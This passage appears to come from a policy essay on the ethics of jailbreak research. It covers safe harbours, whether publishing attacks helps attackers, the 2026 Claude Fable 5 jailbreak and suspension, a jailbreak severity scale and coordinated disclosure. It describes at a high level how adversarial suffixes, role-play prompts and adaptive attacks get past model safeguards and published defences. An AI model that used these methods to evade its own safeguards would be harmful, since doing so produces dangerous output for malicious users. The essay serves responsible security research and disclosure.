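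The developers' own policies have more gaps. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Any legal protection in those programmes may therefore not apply to jailbreak research. Anthropic's general disclosure policy covers testers who do only what is "minimally required" to show that a vulnerability exists. One forbidden answer is enough to show that a jailbreak can work, but measuring how often it works may take hundreds of attempts, which the policy doesn't clearly allow. In 2026 Anthropic also opened a programme through which anyone can report cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement, but the company has no equivalent for jailbreaks involving biological or chemical weapons.

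One objection to safe harbours is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Supporters reply that the protection depends on what people do. For example, HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* terms exclude research done for extortion, and any sensible rules would forbid selling a jailbreak or using the malware it produced.

This reply works well for lawsuits. A promise not to sue greatly helps a university researcher who uses a real name, but does almost nothing for a criminal who uses a false one and has little fear of being sued. The reply works less well for accounts, because when a request for malware arrives, the developer can't yet see what the person will do with the answer, and by the time it finds out, the malware may be in use. Account protection therefore needs either a check in advance or a fast appeal that restores the account afterwards. A university or another outside body should do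 the checking, because if the developer does it, the developer is again choosing its own critics. In either case, the developer could leave its safety classifiers running.

### When testing without permission is justified

A developer's permission matters less than a research subject's consent, because consent protects a person's control over their own life. A company has a fair claim to keep its service running and its customers' data safe, but not to stop those customers from learning that its product is dangerous. Unlike a refusal from Reddit's moderators, a developer's refusal is also weak evidence that the people affected object, since the developer may be protecting its reputation while its users face the risk.

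A researcher who has agreed to a developer's terms should have a reason for breaking them. If an authorised route lets the researcher choose the question and eventually report the answer, there is no good reason to avoid it. If no such route exists, a test without permission can be justified if the finding matters to people outside the company and the test puts only the researcher at risk. In practice, this means using the researcher's own accounts and invented data, sending no more requests than the question requires, and telling the developer the results.

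By this standard, a researcher may script conversations to see whether a popular chatbot gives dangerous advice to suicidal users, even if the terms of service forbid it. Breaking into strangers' mailboxes to show that an agent can be hijacked is not justified, because the researcher could show the same thing with a test mailbox. No one should generate sexual images of children outside an authorised scheme, because the images can depict real children and testers cannot count on good intentions as a defence.

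Even when a test is justified, the company may still close the researcher's account or send a letter from its lawyers. Either would hurt a doctoral student more than a professor, so a supervisor who approves such a test should get the university's legal advice first and not leave the student to run it on a personal account.

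## Does publishing an attack help attackers more than defenders?

A researcher who finds a working jailbreak can keep quiet, tell the developer or publish it. Publishing may get the flaw fixed sooner and warn other developers, but it also gives the method to people who could not have found it themselves. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software usually publish them after warning the company. Jailbreak researchers often borrow their arguments for publishing, but those arguments suit some attacks much better than others.

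### Who gains from the knowledge

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing AI research reduces misuse and when it increases it. They wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, which OpenAI released only in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied that malicious actors could easily build their own text generator and that defenders needed one to study. Security researchers make similar arguments about software flaws.

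Attackers gain from a publication only if they can use the method and didn't already have it. Someone who can't follow the paper gains nothing, and a government laboratory that would have found the method anyway gains little. The people who gain most fall between these two, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Publishing only an insight mainly helps experts who had nearly reached it, while publishing ready-to-run code helps people with little skill.

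AI has since made it easier to turn a paper into a working attack. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, had AI agents turn 30 published jailbreaks into working programs. This took an average of 28 minutes per attack, and the success rates were on average within a percentage point of the published ones. The agents had only the text of the paper for eight of the attacks. In a separate comparison on five attacks, access to the original code raised the average success rate from 66.5% to 86.3%. Leaving out the code therefore still makes the rebuilt attack weaker, but rebuilding it now takes much less programming skill.

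Defenders, too, gain only if the knowledge is new to them and they can use it. Someone must then work on a solution, a good solution must exist, and it must reach everyone at risk. Some knowledge doesn't help defenders at all. For example, the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour build a better bunker.

Ordinary software flaws do well on all of them. A programmer can often write a complete fix within weeks, and users receive it automatically. Flaws are also common enough that attackers would probably have found many of them anyway. Physical locks do badly on them. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible. The only complete remedy was for each building to give up its master keys.

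Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse was often hard to patch, like a flaw in physical locks. For example, criminals had recently imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a voice they know. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing risky AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They did not count the other benefits of open science, so publication might still be right on balance in those cases.

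A jailbreak of a hosted model shares features with both. The weakness is in a computer system, and the developer can change that system for all users at once, but the change may not fully fix the weakness. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes slow progress over a decade of research on much simpler versions of the problem, such as stopping tiny alterations from fooling an image classifier. The developer also has no control over any malware or fraudulent email that the jailbroken model has already written.

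### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hosted chatbot has a flaw that five attackers would find without help and that would stay open for 200 days if no one disclosed it. Each day that one attacker can use the flaw counts as one attacker-day. If a researcher publishes immediately, 100 more attackers learn the method, but the alarm leads the developer to fix the flaw in 10 days. If the researcher tells only the developer, the fix takes 60 days.

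| Decision | Attackers | Days open | Attacker-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 5 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Publish immediately | 105 | 10 | 1,050 |
| Tell the developer privately | 5 | 60 | 300 |
| Publish when no fix is possible | 105 | 200 | 21,000 |

Private notice is clearly best if a fix is possible. If no fix is possible, silence still results in 1,000 attacker-days over the same period, so publication is 21 times worse.

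The near-tie between silence and immediate publication assumes that five attackers would have found the flaw on their own, but researchers rarely know this number. With six, silence does more harm (1,200) than immediate publication (1,060). With 30, immediate publication (1,300) does less harm than even private notice (1,800), because a quick fix then matters more than keeping the method from newcomers.

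Private notice also works only if the developer acts on it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount that in October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. If a developer ignores a report for the full 200 days, private notice results in the same 1,000 attacker-days as silence.

The model counts all attackers equally, although one person seeking a nerve agent matters more than a hundred seeking insults. It also assumes that a fix is complete and has no downside for legitimate users. Most importantly, it omits what other defenders learn. In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) describes finding that more than half of the popular Chrome extensions he studied were open to attack. He reported the individual flaws privately, gave the developers a chance to fix them, and then published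 so that programmers wouldn't keep making the same mistakes in new extensions. Counting attacker-days on one product misses this benefit, which can last for years.

Carlini also holds that the harder a flaw is to patch, the sooner a researcher should publish it, which seems to contradict the last row of the table. One of his examples is Glaze, a tool that adds subtle noise to artists' pictures so that AI models can't learn from them. Carlini helped show that others can remove the noise. Nobody can update a picture that is already online, and each day the flaw stayed secret, more artists would have posted work with protection that didn't work. In the table the number of potential victims stays the same, but the number of artists relying on Glaze was growing, and publication gave them a reason to stop.

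On another occasion he kept a flaw secret for four years. As a student at Berkeley he found that he could change other students' enrolment, in a system so old that everyone who built it had left. Students couldn't stop using it, so a warning would have helped only attackers.

Both decisions make sense if an unfixable flaw is worth publishing when the people at risk can act on the news. Users can often act on a prompt injection, for example by taking away an agent's access to their email. The victims of a jailbreak usually can't, because someone who receives a fraudulent message from a jailbroken model may never have used the model.

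### The suffix paper of 2023

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which set a pattern for later releases, describes a program that searches for a string of text that makes a model more likely to comply when added to a forbidden request. Strings developed on open models also worked on some commercial chatbots, though very rarely on Claude 2.

"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" (2023) disclosed its attack in full, arguing that the method was simple, similar techniques had already appeared and any dedicated team would eventually have found it. The researchers also argued that the added harm was small "for the time being" because hand-written jailbreaks were already circulating widely. They had told the affected companies before publication and expected the published examples to stop working, but they were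 unsure whether anyone could fix the underlying weakness.

The claim that any dedicated team would have found the method is doubtful, even if the method is easy to copy. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers ask why such attacks did not already exist and report that most earlier attacks had failed on this problem.

Their point about existing jailbreaks is stronger. In 2023, someone who wanted a forbidden answer could copy a hand-written prompt from the internet, whereas the search took about 250,000 queries to produce one short string, based on figures in Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), *The Attacker Moves Second*. But this argument covers only the harm from one release at one time, and the 2023 team expected the risks to grow as models began to act on their own.

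### Do attackers already know?

Later papers repeat these reasons. *SALSA* (2026) presents a more efficient way to produce such strings and says this adds no new "attack surface" because the underlying techniques are public. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) similarly argues that malicious users already have the means, since the code for most jailbreaks is open source.

The argument that attackers already have the code is partly circular, since they have it only because earlier researchers released it. If every team points to the previous team's release, the field can build up a large public collection of attacks without anyone having decided that it should. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument for this reason, and want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. A more efficient version of an old technique can also help attackers.

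The argument is stronger when the method came from attackers. *Blind Compliance* (2026) analyses a jailbreak that its creator had publicly claimed. The researchers reasoned that jailbreaks spread freely among enthusiasts but get little study elsewhere, so security researchers would learn more from a paper than jailbreakers would.

The case is less clear for *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), by a team with support from the British government. The team argues that its central idea is natural enough for sophisticated attackers to be exploring something similar already. They may well be, but those attackers gain the least from publication. Less skilled attackers probably would not have had the idea, and they could now give the paper to an AI agent.

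Researchers sometimes discover the same attack independently. Carlini and his colleagues found a way to copy part of a commercial language model, and another group published the same attack a week later. Both groups worked openly, so the case is some evidence about how often experts duplicate each other's work, but little evidence about criminals.

### Secrecy, pressure and untested defences

Secrecy can leave people relying on safeguards that don't work. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One defence marks the trusted parts of the text so that the model pays more attention to them. Attacks from a standard set succeeded as little as 1% of the time against it, but an adapted attack succeeded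 more than 95% of the time.

An attacker doesn't need much expertise to beat a defence far more often than its score on a fixed test suggests. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested defences by giving another language model up to ten attempts at each forbidden request. The success rate against the paper's own best defence for one model rose from 9.7% on a fixed test to 45%. On one of the two models studied, the fixed test also ranked two defences in the wrong order, so a company relying on it would have chosen the weaker one.

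These experiments are a good reason to attack defences hard and publish the results, but a weaker reason to publish new kinds of attack. Nasr's team says existing ideas, applied carefully to each defence, were enough, and Bayoumi's team adapted a method from 2023. Users can learn that a defence fails without learning every step of the attack, although other researchers may need more detail to check the result.

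Another argument for publication is that it forces developers to act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened its reporting channel only for cybersecurity jailbreaks because of outside pressure after the suspension of Fable 5, rather than the severity of the risk. Pressure seems to work, but in this case it came from a government suspending a product, and few researchers could cause that by publishing a paper.

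Published attacks can also keep working for a long time. Fang and colleagues ran their 30 reproduced jailbreaks against OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5.1. Six failed every time, but the average success rate was 29.5%, and one attack published in October 2024 still worked 78% of the time. They did not compare these with unpublished attacks, so publication may have helped somewhat, but it doesn't guarantee a fix. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) also warns that some developers may use a crude fix, training a system to recognise the form of a jailbreak so that it rejects harmless prompts with the same form.

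### Rando's case against most jailbreak papers

Javier Rando thinks researchers should by default avoid working on new jailbreaks. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), he compares the field to ImageNet, an image-recognition contest in which teams competed for small gains in accuracy. A typical jailbreak paper takes models already known to be vulnerable, varies an existing method and raises the success rate by a few points. The most common variation is a new role-play scenario. Defenders already knew that role-play could work, so they learn almost nothing from another scenario.

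Rando contrasts this with research on buffer overflows, a software flaw in which a program writes more data into a space than the space can hold. After a well-known paper explained how to exploit the flaw, the important work found fundamentally different ways to exploit it or ways to defend against it. Researchers did not write hundreds of papers on further examples. Rando thinks the first jailbreak papers, including the one on suffixes, were valuable for the same reason. He notes that researchers still test models with the original suffix method rather than its slightly better successors.

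A way of measuring an attack's value to defenders supports part of this. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, borrow the Shapley value from game theory. They ask how much a defence improves when its builders add one attack to their training material, averaged over every order in which they could add the attacks:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

Here v is the quality of the resulting defence, P is the set of attacks added before attack i, and the sum runs over all n! orders. Suppose adding either of two role-play attacks improves a defence by 10 points, and adding both also improves it by 10. The first one added contributes 10 and the second contributes nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each a value of 5. With a hundred such attacks, each would be worth a tenth of a point to defenders, even though an attacker needs only one that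 works.

The same study's results could also be used to reply to Rando. Zhou's team showed a small model examples from one of ten attack categories at a time and measured how much safer it became. An attack's success rate correlated only weakly with its usefulness for making the model safer (rank correlation 0.215). Optimised suffixes succeeded most often against the undefended model but ranked seventh in usefulness, while role-play never succeeded but ranked second. Ten categories are too few to rule out a much stronger relationship, but the ranking suggests that researchers can't reliably tell by looking at attacks which ones will be useful.

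Models also have unexpected weaknesses. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B resisted half of the attacks that Fang's team reproduced, and the attacks succeeded only 9% of the time on average, but one jailbreak succeeded 82% of the time. A tester who skipped that jailbreak because it looked like another variation would have thought the model much safer than it was. This result is the best reply to Rando because it gives defenders a reason to collect attacks that look unoriginal.

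But this reply mainly justifies running those attacks, not publishing them. A developer can use a new variation in its tests without anyone publishing a paper about it, and a second role-play attack is mostly redundant if the first exposed the same weakness. Another reply is that routine papers train newcomers, some of whom will later do more important work. Newcomers could also learn by reproducing old attacks or breaking new defences, which would give attackers fewer new methods. Rando's standard therefore seems right for publication: a paper that gives attackers a new method should also give defenders knowledge they couldn't have gained from existing methods.

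### What attackers have been seen doing

There is little public evidence about which methods real attackers use. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) covers state-backed hackers and propagandists who used Google's chatbot, Gemini. Hacking groups from more than 20 countries used it, often for help with coding and research. In a few cases, attackers pasted in jailbreaks they had found online, changing only the final instruction, and all of these attempts failed. Google saw no original or persistent efforts to break the model's safeguards.

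Google has also found publicly available malware, used in real operations, that contains prompts meant to stop AI security tools from detecting it. Google does not say whether the prompts worked. Together with the copied jailbreaks, this is fairly direct evidence that attackers reuse published methods.

It is harder to tell where other methods came from. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes state-linked hackers who told Gemini that it was a security expert and asked it to help find flaws in routers. Android malware gave the model a harmless persona for a similar purpose. The attackers could have copied these tricks or thought of them in a few minutes. Google also reports that criminals probably used AI to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw in an administration tool. It doesn't mention a jailbreak, so this case is evidence of AI misuse but not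 of harm from published attacks.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite second-hand accounts that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. They don't say whether the methods came from papers, online forums or the groups' own experiments. Research by one of the two researchers found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques, so attackers may not need to discover anything new.

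None of these reports traces a successful attack to a particular research paper, and none documents attackers independently discovering a sophisticated jailbreak. That is weak evidence that neither happens, because criminals don't say where they learned a technique and a company sees only what people do with its own products. It can easily notice a clumsy attempt that its model refuses, but a successful one may look like an ordinary conversation. It can't see what people do with private copies of open-weight models.

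There isn't enough evidence to estimate the numbers that the attacker-days example needs, but researchers can judge how bad the worst use of an attack would be and whether anybody can fix the flaw. An attack that extracts instructions for a biological weapon and has no known fix should stay private, even if some attackers probably know it already. The benefits of open research justify publishing an attack that produces mild insults.

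### Open-weight models

Nobody can patch downloaded copies of GPT-OSS-120B, so the jailbreak that worked on it 82% of the time will keep working on those copies unless the people who run them add their own protections. This looks like the case in the last row of the table, where publication does enormous damage.

Publishing a jailbreak probably does much less damage when attackers run the model themselves. They can instead retrain the model until it stops refusing, and Blue41, a security group at the Belgian university KU Leuven, argues that malicious users tend to take the easiest route. A published jailbreak then adds few attackers, because the model's refusals were already easy to get around.

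The risk is greater for businesses that build services on a downloaded model. A stranger can't retrain a bakery's assistant, for example, but can jailbreak it or plant a prompt injection in a review that the assistant reads. Each business has to install its own filter or change models. Nobody has a complete list of these businesses, so a private warning can't reach them all, while a public one also reaches attackers. A researcher can reduce the problem by publishing a warning and a working filter before publishing the attack.

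The suffix paper showed that attacks on open-weight models can also work on hosted ones. Before publishing an attack on an open-weight model, a researcher should therefore find out whether it works on the main hosted models, whose developers can still do something about it.

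## How can the severity of a jailbreak be judged?

Whether to publish a jailbreak depends partly on how much damage it could do. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government had to assess the potential damage from a real jailbreak, but they had no agreed way to measure it.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards, meant to keep those skills from the general public.

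Researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of their report and on 12 June put export controls on both models, citing national security. The order barred every foreign national from using them, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day.

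Anthropic tested whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new. Several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tried could write the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had only reached the "safety margin" of probably harmless requests.

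This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report were of little use to attackers. It is weaker evidence that the method itself is of little use, because a prompt that finds easy flaws might also find hard ones. To settle that, testers would have to try the method on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic reports that the method did not expose the ability to find such flaws. It also reports that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but that finding covers the safeguards as a whole.

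Outside opinion was divided. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the jailbreak "alleged" and narrow, but they also argue that narrow jailbreaks are dangerous in high-risk fields. Scientific American pointed out that defenders lose tools when a government can withdraw a model overnight. Mozilla's Firefox team had used an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find 271 vulnerabilities that were later fixed. Companies cut off from such tools may turn to weaker ones or to Chinese rivals. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick posted only that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

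### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

At the start of July, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale was based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10.

The central idea is uplift, meaning what an attacker can do with a jailbreak that they could not do with the tools they already had. The idea is older than the scale. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body, considers companies' safety frameworks most valuable where a model adds risk beyond that of similarly effective existing tools. Anthropic's scale calls uplift "capability gain" and scores it alongside three other things:

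| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many offensive tasks the same technique works on | One vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
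| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | Already public |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization both involve skill, but the first concerns skill at hacking and the second concerns skill at prompting language models, which an excellent hacker may not have. If a jailbroken model lists fifty possible flaws and only an expert can tell which three are real, the capability gain score falls because the attacker still needs that expertise.

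A grader adds the four scores and converts the total into a level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, a standard attack on website databases, gets CJS-0 because it comes from common tutorials.

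Adding the scores makes sense if each point multiplies the expected damage. If, for illustration, each point tripled it, a jailbreak that scored two points higher on breadth and one higher on discoverability would have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times the expected damage. But tripling zero still gives zero, so a sum needs a separate rule for jailbreaks that give attackers no new capability. Under Anthropic's rule, a capability gain of zero ends the scoring at CJS-0. Without it, a famous prompt that only made a model recite a textbook would score points for being easy and well known.

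Graders can raise the level this sum gives, but they can't lower it. They may raise it if they think the sum understates the danger, for example because the jailbreak has already produced an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, because nobody can fix it soon, or because it becomes much worse when combined with another open finding. This rule makes it harder for a company to play down an embarrassing result, but it applies only after the grader has scored the axes, so a company can still get a low level by scoring the capability gain as zero.

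### Log4Shell before and after

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in a huge number of programs. It let attackers run their own code on other people's servers, and it became public in December 2021.

Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbroken model finding the Log4Shell vulnerability at a time when no other tool or model could. This jailbreak would be severe because it would give the attacker a way into servers around the world. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw today, the attacker would gain nothing, because the flaw is well known and scanners already detect it. The capability gain would be zero, so the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

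This is a sensible way to rate an output, but it can badly underrate a method, for the same reason that the weaker models' results didn't fully settle the Amazon case. Careful researchers often demonstrate a jailbreak on an old flaw to avoid creating a new danger. A grader who looks only at the demonstration will rate the jailbreak CJS-0, even if it could help find a new flaw as serious as Log4Shell. One remedy is to test the method, with developers' agreement, on flaws they have fixed but not yet described publicly. This is still fairly safe, and if the jailbroken model finds flaws that weaker models miss, the capability gain is real.

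### Uplift for whom?

Uplift also depends on who the attacker is. We can measure it as the chance of success with the jailbreak minus the chance without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a jailbreak raises an expert's chance of breaking into a company from 60% to 80%, and a beginner's from 1% to 10%. The expert gains 20 percentage points and the beginner gains 9. But if ten experts and a thousand beginners each try once, the jailbreak leads to 2 extra break-ins by experts and 90 by beginners, on average.

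The draft scale gives its highest score for capability gain to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts, and a lower score to those that help only beginners. In this example, that order is right only if an expert's break-in does more than 45 times as much damage as a beginner's. That may well be true, since an expert might shut down a hospital network while a beginner defaces a website. But the ratio has to be measured, and it will differ between types of attack.

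### Developers grading their own models

Anthropic, whose product the government had suspended, concluded that Fable 5's jailbreak was minor. The company had a stake in the result, but it named the models it had compared, so anyone with access to them and to Amazon's report could repeat the test. Most severity gradings come with much less information that outsiders could use to check them.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who support the new scale, say that developers usually grade the jailbreaks of their own models, using rubrics that researchers can't see. The rubrics also differ, so a finding that one company rates as most severe might get a very low rating at another. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to score a successful attack low. They may also have a legal reason, because a written record of a serious danger could later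 help someone suing them for negligence.

People who report jailbreaks have the opposite incentive, since a high score can bring them a larger reward and more attention. An independent grader would therefore be useful to developers too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers publish a rubric detailed enough for an outside expert to apply, and let an independent expert hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and these decisions would be counted in published statistics. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a third party to do the grading eventually. An appeals process seems the better first step because it needs no new institution and would quickly show how often companies and outsiders disagree.

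Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* similarly argues that AI developers who maintain the scale will face doubts about its credibility, as software companies would if they ran their own scoring system. It favors OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, as the maintainer. OWASP is already developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). The article's author is a founding member of AIVSS, so the recommendation is not neutral. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also have people among the founders, although so do several government agencies.

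In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style rating, which covers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). These closely match three of Anthropic's axes. A common rating from the Forum could replace each company's own, but the Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so developers would still write the rules for judging their own products.

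Also in November, the US policy proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) called for the government to set the scale. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, as they already set safety levels for laboratories handling dangerous germs, and independent examiners would check the safeguards. The hazard levels would apply to whole models and determine how strong each model's safeguards must be, but someone would still have to decide how bad a particular jailbreak was.

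### When the score moves

The Log4Shell example works because scanners improved. Scores can also fall because other companies' models are badly protected. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, measured how much it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. (Within a week Gleave was citing a universal jailbreak that had got cyberattack help from GPT-5.6 Sol, so "held" means only that a model survived this test.)

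If a jailbroken Grok counts as an existing tool, then a jailbreak of Fable 5 gives attackers little extra help with any task that Grok can also do. Every developer could make this argument about every other developer's models, and all of their jailbreaks would score low even though attackers had many to choose from. The claim that publishing an attack is harmless because other attacks are already public is circular in the same way. A partial remedy is to compare a jailbreak only with what other models do when their safeguards are working. Graders could also record the absolute harm alongside the uplift. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report does something similar for model risks, listing severity and irreversibility as well as added risk.

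Publishing a jailbreak raises its severity score, because a technique that a trusted reporter keeps secret gets zero for discoverability and one that is already public gets full marks. The higher score correctly reflects the greater present danger, since more people can now use the technique. But it also gives researchers a perverse incentive to publish, because those who stay quiet may get a lower rating and a slower repair.

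Graders could avoid this by giving each secret jailbreak two levels, one for now and one for when it leaks. The developer would set its repair schedule by the higher level. The researcher could also use the difference between the two to estimate roughly how much harm publication could do. If a jailbreak is at CJS-2 while secret and would be at CJS-4 once public, releasing the full technique makes the danger many times greater. A paper doesn't have to include the full technique. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* separates information that only documents a weakness from information that materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources an attacker needs.

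Jailbreaks have also become easier to weaponize. AI agents can now rebuild published jailbreaks, so a 2024 severity score that assumed weaponization took days of skilled work would be too low today. Every severity score should carry a date, and serious findings that remain unfixed should be scored again when the available tools change.

### Harms that the scale doesn't cover

The draft covers cyberattacks only. The chemical-weapon jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported to SpaceXAI has no place on it.

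The scale's axes could be adapted to weapons, but measuring uplift would be harder. Anthropic could measure it for software flaws by giving weaker models the same code and seeing whether they found the same flaws, but nobody can responsibly build a pathogen to check whether a model's instructions work. Testers therefore have to rely on expert opinion or harmless stand-in tasks. Help for beginners may also deserve more weight in biology, because a single successful attack could kill a great many people. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to extend the scale to other catastrophic risks, and name BioTIER as an existing standard that a published rubric could draw on.

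For some harms, uplift is the wrong measure. Suppose a jailbreak gets a chatbot to encourage a distressed user to harm themselves. The user learns nothing they couldn't have found elsewhere, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak scores CJS-0. But the encouragement does the damage, and the victim is the user, who may have worn down the model's safeguards over a long conversation without intending an attack. A useful scale for this harm would measure how easily an ordinary user could get such an answer, how vulnerable those users are and how strongly the model urges them on. Hate speech and the exposure of someone's private data also harm people without giving an attacker new abilities.

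0DIN, which pays researchers for reporting flaws in AI models, has a more general scale called the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework, also inspired by CVSS. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes it as a way to rank jailbreak methods across models, topics and scenarios. One of its main dimensions is "blast radius", or impact across models. The company uses the framework to sort the hundreds of reports it receives each month, and later had to add seven scoring attributes for types of harm the framework had missed. AIVSS is broader still and includes poisoned training data and misaligned agents. A scale that covers everything can be used to compare a malware jailbreak with one that produces hate speech, but the comparison depends on how the scale's designers weigh the two harms. Separate scales don't require that judgement, though a company with one repair team will still have to make it when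 deciding what to fix first.

### What a single number leaves out

Resilient Cyber's main worry comes from experience with CVSS. The newsletter cites research in which choosing software flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone did no better than choosing at random. CVSS doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected computer is exposed to the internet. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has now dropped it as the basis for federal repair deadlines. Security teams can supplement CVSS with a system that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw within 30 days. A similar forecast for jailbreaks would need records of many real attacks, and hardly any are public.

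The draft CJS scale also leaves out where the model is used. A jailbreak that is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot is an emergency in an agent that controls a company's servers. Resilient Cyber expects that organisations will have to adjust for this themselves, and predicts from the history of CVSS that most won't.

Graders can judge the severity of an agent's jailbreak by what the agent did. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a severity scale based on the actions in an agent's logs. In one test, a defence appeared perfect because the success check counted only emails to the attacker, but the agent was leaking information through another tool. Another defence lowered the attack success rate but made the worst outcomes worse. Graders also agreed far more about the severity of an action than graders in earlier work had about how fully a chatbot's answer complied with a harmful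 request. This is encouraging for independent grading, at least when there are actions to grade.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends publishing the components separately: how fully the model complied, how harmful the result was, what resources the attack required and how much the outcome depended on the test settings. It also suggests plotting success against the number of attempts. The paper is about attack success rates, but the same advice suits the CJS scale, because two very different jailbreaks can have the same total. One might give experts a powerful new tool but be so hard to find that almost nobody can use it, while the other gives a small advantage to anyone who can copy a prompt from a forum. The developer should fix both quickly, but the researcher has much more reason to keep the first secret.

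## Who should be told about an attack, and how long should publication wait?

In coordinated disclosure of a jailbreak, researchers reproduce the attack, work out which companies it affects and report it to them privately. They then agree on an embargo, during which nobody makes the flaw public. After checking the fix, they publish. Each of these steps is harder with language models than with ordinary software.

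### A disclosure that worked

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes an attack that copied part of a commercial language model. The researchers worked with the developers of all the affected products and published only after defences were in place. They also sent advance copies of the paper to every company that might be affected, even where they couldn't confirm that the attack worked.

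Lent and colleagues cite this as a good example, but they found no coordinated disclosure reported in any of the 80 papers they surveyed. In many of those papers, the researchers attacked old models or ones they had trained themselves, so they often had no obvious company to tell. But those who attacked newer commercial models didn't say whether they had told anyone either.

The 2024 attack was well suited to coordinated disclosure because it relied on details that a company's service returned to its customers, and a company could change the service without retraining the model. The embargo could still have failed, because the other group that found the same attack might have published it before the fixes were ready. An embargo agreement should therefore cover what happens if the attack becomes public early.

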